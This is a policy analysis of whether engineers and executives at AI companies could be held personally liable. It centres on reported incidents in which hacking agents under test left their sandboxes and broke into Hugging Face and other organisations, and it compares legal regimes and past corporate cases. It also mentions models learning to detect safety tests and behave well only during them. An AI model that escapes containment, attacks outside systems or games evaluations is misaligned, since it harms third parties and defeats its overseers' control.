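To use the defence in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have had to justify its monitoring of the tests and its response to the early warnings. Like an engineer accused of malpractice, it could have pointed to similar lapses at other developers, so the offence would be much stronger alongside written safety standards. Slabe also sets no figure for the harm threshold. If Congress had set it as high as the ARCH Act does, prosecutors could not have brought the case.

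The words "developed and deployed" leave a gap when one organisation develops a model and another deploys it. Anthropic developed the model that attacked a software project in July, but the UK AI Security Institute was running it. Congress would have to decide whether the developer or the outside tester should answer for the tester's precautions in such cases.

A fine has the same limit as damages, but the court orders that can come with a conviction could affect even a company with no money left. Prosecutors could seek these orders after a moderate accident, before any catastrophe. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes that the threat of a public trial will change how companies behave. But the offence would punish only the company. Prosecutors would not need to prove who had refused to pay for better monitoring, and that person could keep their job and bonus.

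## Which individuals would answer, and for what

Supporters of personal liability want the law to hold responsible the person who refused to pay for better monitoring. Their proposals differ in whom they cover, how much fault a prosecutor or plaintiff must prove, and what the penalty is. People on both sides of the debate use "personal liability" for laws as different as one that jails executives for lying to inspectors and one that makes engineers financially liable for accidents.

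### The person, the fault and the sanction

Four kinds of people could have to answer for a dangerous test. An engineer sets it up or watches it run. The responsible manager approves it and can stop it. An executive sets the deadline and the budget, and a director should make sure the executives have some way of noticing trouble. Because engineers usually know the most about a particular test and executives have the most power over it, a law that holds people liable only if they had both detailed knowledge and full authority may apply to nobody.

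Lawyers rank fault mainly by the person's state of mind. The table applies the usual ranking to a manager in charge of a test from which a hacking agent escapes.

| Fault | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person wanted the forbidden result | The manager has the agents attack a rival |
| Knowledge | The person knew the facts that made the act wrong | The manager signs that the sandbox is sealed, knowing that it is open |
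| Recklessness | The person saw a serious risk and took it without good reason | The manager reads a warning that nobody is monitoring the agents, and runs the test to save a week |
| Carelessness | The person missed a risk that a reasonable manager would have seen | The manager never asks whether the sandbox can reach the internet |
| Position alone | The person had authority over the activity | The manager was on holiday and knew nothing about the test |

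Some statutes add gross negligence, which is carelessness far below the normal standard. Criminal law rarely punishes people for their position alone.

The possible sanctions are damages, fines, a ban from the industry and prison. The company or its insurer often pays the damages and fines. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law lets a company pay its staff's legal costs, damages and even fines if they acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think they were breaking the law. The company can also buy them insurance that covers more than it is allowed to pay itself, though insurers normally exclude proven fraud.

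California goes further by requiring employers, under section 2802 of its labour code, to cover what employees lose by doing their jobs or obeying instructions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that the instructions were unlawful. If someone won damages from an ordinary engineer in San Francisco, the company would usually end up paying.

A manager must serve a prison sentence or a ban personally, but a company can reimburse a fine. A legislature that wants managers to bear their own fines therefore has to forbid reimbursement. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) forbids firms to reimburse the fines it imposes on people who work in finance, and it also bans insurance against them.

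### Responsible officers

Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs it shipped were too weak or wrongly labelled. Prosecutors did not have to show that he knew this, and the jury convicted him although it could not agree about the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a manager can at least find out what the firm is shipping, whereas the public is helpless. It held that anyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment could be guilty. Gurney, Shapiro and Mays note in *The Crime of Doing Nothing* that the Court refused to explain how to identify such people, and trusted prosecutors to choose them with "conscience and circumspection".

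The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the matter in *United States v. Park*. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with over 35,000 employees. According to the opinion, the FDA wrote to him in April 1970 about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In 1971 it found similar conditions in Baltimore, including evidence of rodents. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park did not. He accepted that he was responsible for sanitation, as for everything else in the company, but said he had left it to subordinates he had reason to trust. The 1970 letter undermined that defence, because the FDA had already warned him that the arrangement was failing. The Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three.

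A prosecution under this doctrine has three steps:

1. Prosecutors prove that the company broke a rule that protects the public, such as the ban on exposing food to contamination. Nobody need have meant to break it.
2. They prove that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the officer failed to.
3. The officer may offer evidence of having been powerless. Prosecutors must then disprove that claim beyond reasonable doubt.

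Powerlessness to prevent a violation is a narrow defence. The headnotes to *Park*, which the FDA reproduces, describe a duty to look for violations and, above all, to set up measures that prevent them, so an officer who was merely busy has no defence. The penalties, however, are moderate. According to the website of The Federal Criminal Attorneys, a law firm, a first violation without fraudulent intent carries up to a year in prison, and intent to defraud or mislead raises the maximum to three years.

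The three dissenting justices in *Park* thought a jury should at least have to find the officer careless. Their objection has some force, because a conviction implies wrongdoing, and a manager's very good system can still fail once. The counterargument is that customers cannot inspect the warehouse, and that it is so hard to prove what presidents of large companies knew that a stricter test would let most of them off.

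Congress could not simply extend the doctrine to AI, because the first step requires that somebody has broken a clear rule. Food companies must keep rats away from food, but no federal statute requires AI developers to keep agents under test off the internet. If Congress wrote that rule, the doctrine would fit quite well, since managers know how to seal a network. It would fit badly with a rule against models having dangerous tendencies, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model has none, so an officer could often honestly claim to have been powerless.

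### Britain's senior managers

After the 2008 banking crisis, British regulators struggled to hold any senior banker responsible. In 2013 a parliamentary commission described how executives said they didn't know what happened below them. When they couldn't say that, they argued that everyone had taken part in the decision. The commission called this argument the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects took part in the murder.

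The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most of British finance, is meant to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. A firm must get a regulator's approval before anyone takes a top job such as chief executive or head of risk. Each of these senior managers has a written statement of responsibilities. Banks and other large firms must also keep a map of how the responsibilities fit together, so that a regulator can see who is in charge of what and whether anything is missing.

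When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator consults these documents to find the senior manager responsible for that activity at the time. It must then show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament first intended managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped this requirement before it came into force. The regulator can fine or censure a manager, restrict what they do, or ban them from the industry. Senior bankers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail commit a separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

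Most staff below that level do not need the regulator's approval. The firm must certify every year that anyone whose job could let them do significant harm is fit to do it. These jobs include approving or monitoring trading algorithms, which is probably the closest any existing system of personal accountability comes to the work of an AI engineer. Nearly all other employees, except staff such as cooks and cleaners, must follow short conduct rules on honesty and reasonable care.

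An AI version could name one manager for each of the main sources of danger: training runs, the security of tests, access to the weights, release, and the response to alarms. Outsiders could then tell from a document who could have prevented an accident. Companies would also find it harder to appoint a powerless junior to take the blame, because the regulator would have to approve the appointment first. The design suits a young industry better than the responsible-officer doctrine, since what counts as "reasonable steps" can change as methods improve.

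The same words are also its main weakness, because a manager could defend loose monitoring by pointing to equally loose monitoring at other developers, as in a malpractice case. Managers also have a reason to spend time building a file that will look good later. The system also depends on a regulator that knows the industry well. Britain had two large financial regulators when the system began, whereas the United States has none for frontier AI.

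### Signed certifications

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose former chief executives claimed not to have known about the false figures. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a statement with every quarterly and annual report, certifying that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement, and that its figures fairly present the company's finances. They must also accept responsibility for internal controls, state that they have evaluated how well the company's disclosure procedures work, and confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

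Section 906 requires a shorter certificate. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not comply faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if the false certification was wilful.

The officer answers for the accuracy of the statement, not for the company's results. A chief executive can honestly certify terrible losses, and an AI executive could honestly certify that a model has dangerous abilities and that two of its safeguards do not work. Certification is much easier to apply to an immature science than a duty to prevent harm, because the signer does not have to predict what the model will do. Many companies also ask lower-level managers to sign for their own parts before the chief executive signs for the whole, which leads managers to report problems to their superiors.

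An executive who knows little can sign a certificate with a clear conscience. The duty to evaluate the controls is meant to prevent this, and it would have to be at least as detailed for AI. To make it hard for signers to remain ignorant by accident, it should probably require them to answer direct questions in writing, such as whether any agent has reached the internet without permission since the last certificate, or whether any employee has warned that monitoring is inadequate.

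Developers that sell shares to the public already fall under the act. Their officers must certify that procedures exist to bring important information to their attention, and that information could include an AI accident large enough to matter to investors. The certificate is of no use, though, when an accident endangers the public without affecting the share price.

### The perjury clause in SB 1047

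California came close to requiring something similar for AI. SB 1047, as Senator Wiener introduced it in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to send the state an annual certificate of compliance "under penalty of perjury", signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. A developer that claimed its model was safe enough to be exempt from most of the bill's duties would have had to certify the basis for that claim in the same way.

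Opponents of the bill told founders that they could go to jail for failing to foresee how somebody would misuse their software. Wiener replied that this was false in an open letter on 1 July 2024 to two of those opponents, Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Perjury in California carries two to four years in prison, but it requires stating something important as true while knowing it to be false, so a developer who made an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have committed it.

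Wiener was right about the law, but his opponents had a smaller point. Signers would have had to swear to judgments that experts dispute, such as whether a set of tests gave reasonable assurance against catastrophe. A prosecutor would have found it very hard to prove that a signer did not believe such a judgment, but a cautious engineer at a small company might not have wanted to risk prosecution.

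In mid-August Wiener amended the bill, replacing the sworn certificate with a signed statement of compliance and the criminal penalties with civil ones. The criminal penalties were a mild form of personal liability, since they punished deliberate lying, but they had given rise to a rumour that the state would imprison programmers. Newsom still vetoed the amended bill the next month. SB 53 fines companies for false statements about catastrophic risk but does not require a sworn certificate from any named person.

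Lying to a federal agency about something important is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, so a federal reporting law would not need its own perjury clause. If the FRONTIER Act passed, an employee who deliberately falsified an incident report could be prosecuted, even though the bill's own penalties fall on developers.

### Hacking law and the Hawley-Murphy bill

Some lawyers think the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on hacking, already gives prosecutors what they need. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that one of its offences covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without permission and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run a model that was built to exploit software, had its safeguards off and could reach the internet. *AI Gone Rogue* also cites *United States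 v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers without further direction from him.

Neither argument is strong against an individual at an AI company. That offence requires intentional access, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's machines and misjudged only how much trouble it would cause. No one has shown that anybody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. More broadly, Just Security says that a model's unpredictability arguably protects its makers where the law requires proof of knowledge.

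The gap matters more because the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said the need to prove intent could limit criminal cases (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). He proposed remedies, mainly against companies, that would let victims sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack, with strict liability if the attack kills or seriously injures someone (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

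The next day, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a criminal remedy, the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the hacking law to make "AI agent operators and developers" liable, according to Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest description. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies.

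The bill may or may not cover individuals, depending on how it defines an operator and a developer, and the public descriptions support both readings. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (LaCasse and Graham, 2026) describes penalties for developers and operators without separating people from companies. Hawley told the hearing that when an agent does serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", but he was talking about manufacturers of a product. According to 葉, Murphy wants both companies and their senior executives punished, and said that the executives could go to prison.

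The law that the bill would amend gives Murphy's reading some support. Its offences apply to "whoever" commits them, and its definition of a person includes individuals as well as firms. Unless the bill's own definitions are narrower, an individual could therefore be an operator. An executive, or an engineer who trained one part of a model, would less clearly count as its "developer". Courts might well decide that the company is the developer and its staff are only employees. If Congress wants executives to be liable, it should name them, as it did in the Clean Water Act, which lists "any responsible corporate officer" among the persons who can commit its crimes.

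Roll Call reported Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design, but "should have known" is a negligence standard. Every frontier developer knows from its own tests that its agents can hack, so a case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That may be a fair test for a company, which can only lose money, but imprisoning someone for choosing unreasonable safeguards without realising that the choice was dangerous would be much harsher than most American criminal law.

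Hawley's earlier GUARD Act is similarly ambiguous but sets a higher standard of fault. As introduced in the U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2025), the bill would make it a crime to design, develop or make available a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard" of certain risks to minors. Those verbs could describe an engineer's daily work, but *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office, presents the penalties as falling on companies.

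### Proposals aimed at executives

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should prevent the creation of AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and capable, partly through liability. Building or running such a system would count as an abnormally dangerous activity, so the company would be strictly liable. Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Safe harbours would keep developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems under ordinary liability.

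This applies the strict rule to the company and the forgiving one to the individual, which seems right because only the company can spread the cost of bad luck. Aguirre also excludes ordinary engineers. But gross negligence depends on an accepted standard of care, which the industry still lacks.

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) proposes punishing leaders who release a system knowing that it poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the law should be civil or criminal. Tsetis, whose investments include Anthropic and xAI, co-founded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol and recalls lying awake because he was legally responsible for the safety of its supplements. He argues that personal liability makes managers worry about what a testing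 checklist leaves out, so they want bad news early and are more willing to delay a product.

Supplements fall under the same statute as Acme's food, so the law that kept Tsetis awake was partly the responsible-officer doctrine. He is asking for a less strict rule for AI, since most of his examples involve leaders who knew of the problem. His evidence is his own memory of one company, and an AI executive who delays a release may lose far more to competitors than a supplement maker would. But he invests in AI companies, so he has little to gain by exaggerating the benefits of prosecuting their managers.

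The economist Dean Baker argues in Resilience's *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (2026) that existing laws are sufficient if prosecutors use them, and that AI companies and the people who run them should face the prospect of large payments and possibly jail. He looks to the states because he does not trust the present Justice Department to act in the public interest. His examples are disasters more ordinary than human extinction, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic lights and causes fatal crashes, or one that falsifies the results of a drug trial.

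State prosecutors could bring a manslaughter case over deaths like those, but they would need to prove an individual's criminal negligence. This is easiest when one manager ignored one clear warning. The drunk driving comparison in Baker's title would support a stronger policy than his. Police can arrest drunk drivers before they hit anybody, because driving drunk is itself a crime. The equivalent for AI would be to punish managers for running a forbidden test, whether or not an agent escaped.

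### Should ordinary engineers be liable?

Aguirre, Tsetis and Baker all focus liability on the people at the top. Somebody who wants to include ordinary engineers would argue that engineers know the dangers better than anyone, could refuse to go ahead, and will do as they are told unless they face personal risk. If all of this were true, leaving them out would make little sense, because following instructions is a poor excuse for a person who understood the danger and could have stopped.

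Some of the people who build frontier AI know the risk, but only in part. At OpenAI, the team that noticed the message board in May and the people who led the July response each had only part of the evidence. Anthropic's intrusions are a clearer case of people not knowing the risk. Whoever left the test environments unsealed evidently did not realise they were unsealed, since staff had told the models that they had no internet access. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three organisations first found to be affected had not noticed the intruders either.

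**They could have prevented it.** The on-call staff who received the alarm on 27 June could have stopped the evaluation but decided not to. The two employees who asked for better monitoring could not have prevented it, since they could only send emails. An engineer who resigns may change nothing, because the company can give the task to a colleague. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified at the September hearing, left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, and he says the race to automate AI research has continued.

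The threat of prosecution would not have changed what those two employees did, since they warned their executives without it. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Employees like these need protection and authority more than the threat of prosecution. That threat could more plausibly change the behavior of people who do not speak up, but nobody knows how many of them there are.

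The argument for personal liability works for a small group of engineers who knowingly falsify a test result, secretly disable a monitor or conceal a model's escape, because they could choose not to. If a law requires proof that the person acted knowingly, it can cover this group without exposing everyone else to liability.

When many officials each contribute a little to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the person did, and blaming the organisation, because that lets every individual off. He wanted to judge people by what they contributed, what they knew and how free they were to choose otherwise, and he did not accept the excuse that somebody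 else would have done the same thing.

Many people contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI, staff connected the sandboxes to a file service that had its own internet access because models needed to install software. Other people designed the training, chose the tasks, left the monitoring off or let the test continue after an alarm. Almost all of these decisions look reasonable, or at least forgivable, on their own. By Thompson's test, the most blameworthy people were probably those who received an explicit warning and had the power to act on it.

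A prosecutor under public pressure might choose differently. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. She argues that the human operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off when the plane's speed sensors iced up, leaving pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that height to deal with a confusing emergency. Early public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

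The on-call engineer at an AI company has a very similar job. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agents took roughly 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in under two days, or about one every ten seconds, too fast for a human to assess each one. If the law punished whoever was on duty, companies could comply by keeping somebody on duty. An executive can become a crumple zone too, if the company gives them the title and the legal exposure but not the budget. The defence of powerlessness should protect that executive and lead the prosecutor to ask who did control the budget.

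### The Hugging Face incident under each design

None of the three established designs applied to OpenAI's tests in July. The table shows who might have had to answer under each if it had applied. It also covers present law and the two most specific proposals. It is based on public accounts, whereas a court would need the emails and records themselves.

| Rule | Who might answer | Possible sanction |
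|---|---|---|
| Hacking law today | Probably no individual | None likely |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | The company; executives only if they count as developers or operators | Criminal penalties and damages |
| Responsible-officer doctrine, with a rule that tests be sealed and monitored | The executives with authority over the tests, possibly including the chief executive | Fine or up to a year in prison, if the penalties matched those for food |
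| Senior-manager regime | The manager named for the security of tests | Fine or ban |
| Signed safety certificate | The signer, but only for a knowing falsehood | Fine or prison |
| Aguirre's proposal | Executives or directors who were grossly negligent | Damages, and prison in the worst cases |

The responsible-officer doctrine would reach highest in the company. The employees' emails about poor monitoring would have warned executives of the problem, as the FDA's letter warned Park. An executive who had read them could hardly claim to have relied on subordinates who had said the arrangement was not working. A chief executive would not be excused because he had little to do with security decisions, as employees reportedly said of Sam Altman, since Park was convicted even though he had delegated sanitation. The company could have paused the tests at any time, so powerlessness would be a weak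 defence for anyone with the authority to pause them.

Two executives reportedly made many of the day-to-day security decisions. A British-style regulator would first use a map of responsibilities to establish which of them, if either, had the final word on these tests. It would then ask what that manager did after the emails and after the file service failed on 4 July. Restarting the tests within days, without first finding out what the agents had been doing on the service, does not look like a reasonable step. But the manager could reply that the security team had closed the gaps it knew about and that nobody had passed on what the other team saw in May. I think a fine would be more likely than a ban, and either would be far more likely than a criminal conviction under present law.

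A certificate would have helped only if it had been due at the right time. Public companies file their quarterly reports several weeks after the quarter ends, so a certificate covering April to June might have arrived after the break-in. A certificate due before each major test of dangerous abilities would have been better timed. Somebody would have had to ask in early July whether any agent had reached the internet without permission, and the team that saw this happen in May could have answered. An executive who then certified that it hadn't happened would have been lying. Disclosing it and going ahead would not have been an offence under this design, though the disclosure would be strong evidence of recklessness under others.

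The on-call staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June would probably face no penalty under any row of the table. British conduct rules require ordinary employees to use reasonable care, but a regulator would have to show that their decision fell below what it could expect of people in their position with the information they had. Axios reports that responders had traced the alarm to agents using the message board to move through the network, so they had important information. It is not publicly known whether they had clear instructions on when to stop a test, but OpenAI's later promise to write clearer ones suggests that they did not.

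## What happened when individuals were held to account

No court or regulator appears to have punished an individual for an accident with a frontier model, so the evidence on personal liability comes from other industries. The table lists seven people whom American and British authorities pursued after frauds or technical failures. Five of them received a penalty.

| Person and role | What the authorities alleged | Outcome |
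|---|---|---|
| James Liang, Volkswagen engineer | Deception: he helped build software that cheated emissions tests | 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine (2017) |
| Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX | Deception: he misled the FAA about flight software | A jury acquitted him (2022) |
| Timothy Brown, security chief at the software company SolarWinds | Deception: he misled investors about the company's security | The regulator dropped the case (2025) |
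| Joe Sullivan, security chief at Uber | Concealment: he hid a data breach from federal investigators | Three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (2023) |
| Daniel Duncan and Jack Gillum, structural engineers of the Hyatt Regency walkways | Poor technical judgment: gross negligence and misconduct | Both lost their Missouri licences |
| Carlos Abarca, technology chief at the British bank TSB | Poor technical judgment: he relied too heavily on a supplier's assurance | A fine of £81,620 (2023) |

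### Deception

In about 2006 Volkswagen began designing a new diesel engine for the American market. When Liang and his colleagues realised that it could not meet the emissions limits, they created software that recognised the official laboratory test and made the cars run cleanly only during it. Volkswagen assigned Liang to make the software work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, he also attended some of the meetings where colleagues lied to regulators. He helped them continue the lie after an independent study found that the cars' emissions were over 30 times higher on the road than in the laboratory.

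Liang pleaded guilty and cooperated. The judge took his cooperation into account but still imposed a harsher sentence than prosecutors had requested. DW reported that they had asked for no more than three years in prison and a $20,000 fine.

Intent was fairly easy to prove, because software that detects an emissions test in order to behave differently has no honest purpose. An AI engineer could do something very similar by training a model to recognise safety tests and behave well only during them. The training data and code would probably reveal the engineer's intent. But models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so a prosecutor would have to prove that someone had trained the model to do so deliberately.

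Forkner's case depended on what he knew and when. He dealt with the FAA officials who decided how much training 737 MAX pilots would need. Prosecutors said he learned in 2016 that MCAS, the software later involved in both crashes, also operated at low speed, and that he kept this from the officials. Their best-known evidence was a message in which he told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The message helped the defence as much as the prosecution because it included the word "unknowingly".

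Lawyers for Mark Forkner, Boeing's former 737 MAX chief technical pilot, called him a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials who wanted to avoid blame, CBS News reported. Testimony took less than three days. The jury acquitted him of every charge on 23 March 2022, according to a note added to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. One juror told reporters that the case looked more like a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to *Flying*.

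The action against Brown followed the discovery in 2020 of a Russian intelligence operation that had sent malicious code to thousands of SolarWinds customers by hiding it in the company's software updates. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and Brown in October 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cases of Ex-Uber Officer, SolarWinds Offer Data Security Lessons* (2026) calls it the first SEC enforcement action to charge a chief information security officer. The SEC alleged that a statement on the company's website described good security practices when internal documents described poor ones. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let a narrow fraud claim against Brown continue, as Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) explains.

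The SEC dropped the remaining claims on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring them again. Its notice, SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes the decision to the agency's discretion and adds that the decision does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. The dismissal is therefore little evidence of whether Brown misled anyone or how the SEC would treat another security chief. Brown had spent more than two years facing a possible fine and a possible ban from serving as an officer of a public company.

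### Concealment

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Uber over a 2014 data breach when the company hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor. In November 2016 he testified under oath about Uber's security. Ten days later he learned that hackers had got in again through the same weakness, this time taking records of about 57 million users and drivers. He told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*.

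Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement. It presented the payment as a bug bounty, a reward companies offer researchers who report security flaws. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't. In 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had not downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

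A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing the hackers' crime. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld both convictions in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case in its *Order List* (2026) for 29 June, which ended his appeal nine and a half years after the breach.

Many security chiefs saw the conviction as a threat to anyone who has to make hard decisions during a breach. The judge, William Orrick, received 186 letters supporting Sullivan, at least one signed by more than 50 security chiefs. Some writers said a prison sentence would make them afraid to do their jobs. Orrick replied at the sentencing that he doubted they understood the facts, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. He was right that the jury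 had not convicted Sullivan for poor security or an honest mistake under pressure, but the letters show how people in the profession understood the case, and that affects who applies for the job.

### Poor technical judgment

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed onto a crowd, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. In the original design, each walkway hung separately from long steel rods attached to the ceiling. The steel fabricator proposed shorter rods, so that the lower walkway would hang from the upper one. This doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway, which were too weak to meet the building code even in the original design.

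Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the change and vouched for it without doing the calculations. Structure magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* adds that neither he nor his superior, Jack Gillum, reviewed the fabricator's drawings, although their firm's policy called for a closer check of connections whose failure could bring down the structure. Duncan testified that he had expected the fabricator to design the connections, but the fabricator had understood from the engineer's drawings that Duncan had already designed them.

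Under Missouri's licensing rules, Gillum was responsible because he had put his professional seal on the drawings. After 27 days of hearings, the state's commission found in a 442-page decision that both Duncan and Gillum had been grossly negligent, and that Gillum was also responsible for Duncan's work. In *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision to revoke both men's licences and their firm's certificate. Any board that judged AI engineers would need similar expertise and patience.

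The case also involved false assurances. Duncan told the architects that the connection was safe when he didn't know whether it was. The architects later asked for a review of the lobby's design, and Gillum misled them and the hotel's owner about whether he had done it.

In April 2018 TSB moved about 5.2 million customers' accounts to a new computer platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed. Customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, all 550 branches were disrupted, and some problems lasted for months. SABIS, a sister company of TSB, had built the platform with the help of many suppliers. Abarca, whom no one accused of dishonesty, was the senior manager responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, and he had run SABIS's Spanish arm before joining TSB.

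The *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' stability, explains what Abarca did wrong. Two weeks before the move, SABIS sent a letter saying it was confident the platform would be ready. Some of the letter's assurances were expectations rather than facts. Tests were unfinished, and several suppliers had added caveats. Abarca told colleagues they could rely on the letter, but he did not attach it to his own statement or find out whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers. He also had not ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller launches went badly. The PRA concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position. It reduced his fine from £116,600 because he agreed to settle, and fined the bank £18.9 million.

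Abarca's case is the closest of the six to the choices that managers face before a major AI test. He knew of problems, had a deadline, and accepted a reassuring document when he should have asked for evidence. The case also shows that a regulator can punish an individual for poor judgment in a complicated technical project without proving that they lied. His penalty was far milder than Liang's, which seems proportionate.

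### Who could have prevented the harm

Duncan or Gillum could have prevented the Hyatt collapse with a calculation that was part of the job. According to accounts of the case in engineering ethics courses, their firm asked three times for a representative on the building site, and the owner refused to pay for one. That refusal may have removed a chance to catch the mistake, but it does not excuse them for skipping the calculation.

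Abarca had a good deal of power too, and had played a key part in postponing the move the previous autumn. But TSB publicly announced the new target date almost a month before it had finished the revised plan, which must have made a second postponement harder. Sullivan had no part in the original attack on Uber, but he could have told the FTC about it and was convicted for failing to do so. Liang could have refused to work on the software, but Volkswagen would probably have found another engineer, so his refusal alone might not have protected anyone from the fumes. Forkner did not control MCAS's design and could at most have given the FAA better information about it.

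In most of these cases more senior people escaped punishment or received less:

- American prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. A German court began his trial in 2024 and soon suspended it because of his health. Some managers did go to prison. Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen executive who had pleaded guilty by the time of Liang's sentencing, as Gardner Web's *Convicted VW Diesel Engineer Gets 40 Months in U.S. Prison* reported, later received seven years.
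- Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges, according to Flying, although the company had agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement. Its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million in 2022 to settle SEC claims that he had misled investors after the crashes.
- Uber's chief executive at the time of the breach, Travis Kalanick, learned of it within about six hours, The Record says, and Sullivan later told him that the hackers had signed the agreement. Prosecutors never charged him. Orrick called him "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan".
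- TSB's chief executive, Paul Pester, left within months of the failed move, but neither British regulator announced a fine against him.

Only in the Hyatt case was the head of the firm held to account. Gillum was its president, and his seal made him responsible no matter how much of the work he had delegated. Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, had not testified to the FTC or approved the false statements about encryption. Laws against lying apply mainly to the people who make statements to regulators, and chief executives can leave that to others. Legislators who want to hold the head of an AI company liable would therefore need to require a named executive to sign the company's statements to regulators, or give that executive a duty that they keep even after delegating the work.

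Britain's regime can penalise chief executives. In 2018 the regulators fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. But he had done this himself, and few chief executives will make the operational decisions behind a technical failure.

The cases were also slow. Abarca's fine came five years after the failed migration, and the Hyatt engineers' appeal ended six and a half years after the collapse. At an AI company, most of the staff involved could have left before a case that long was decided. A slow penalty can still deter, but it does little to stop the same person from making a similar decision the following month. Quickly suspending the person's authority while an investigation continued would do more to prevent that.

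### Bankers whose own wealth was at risk

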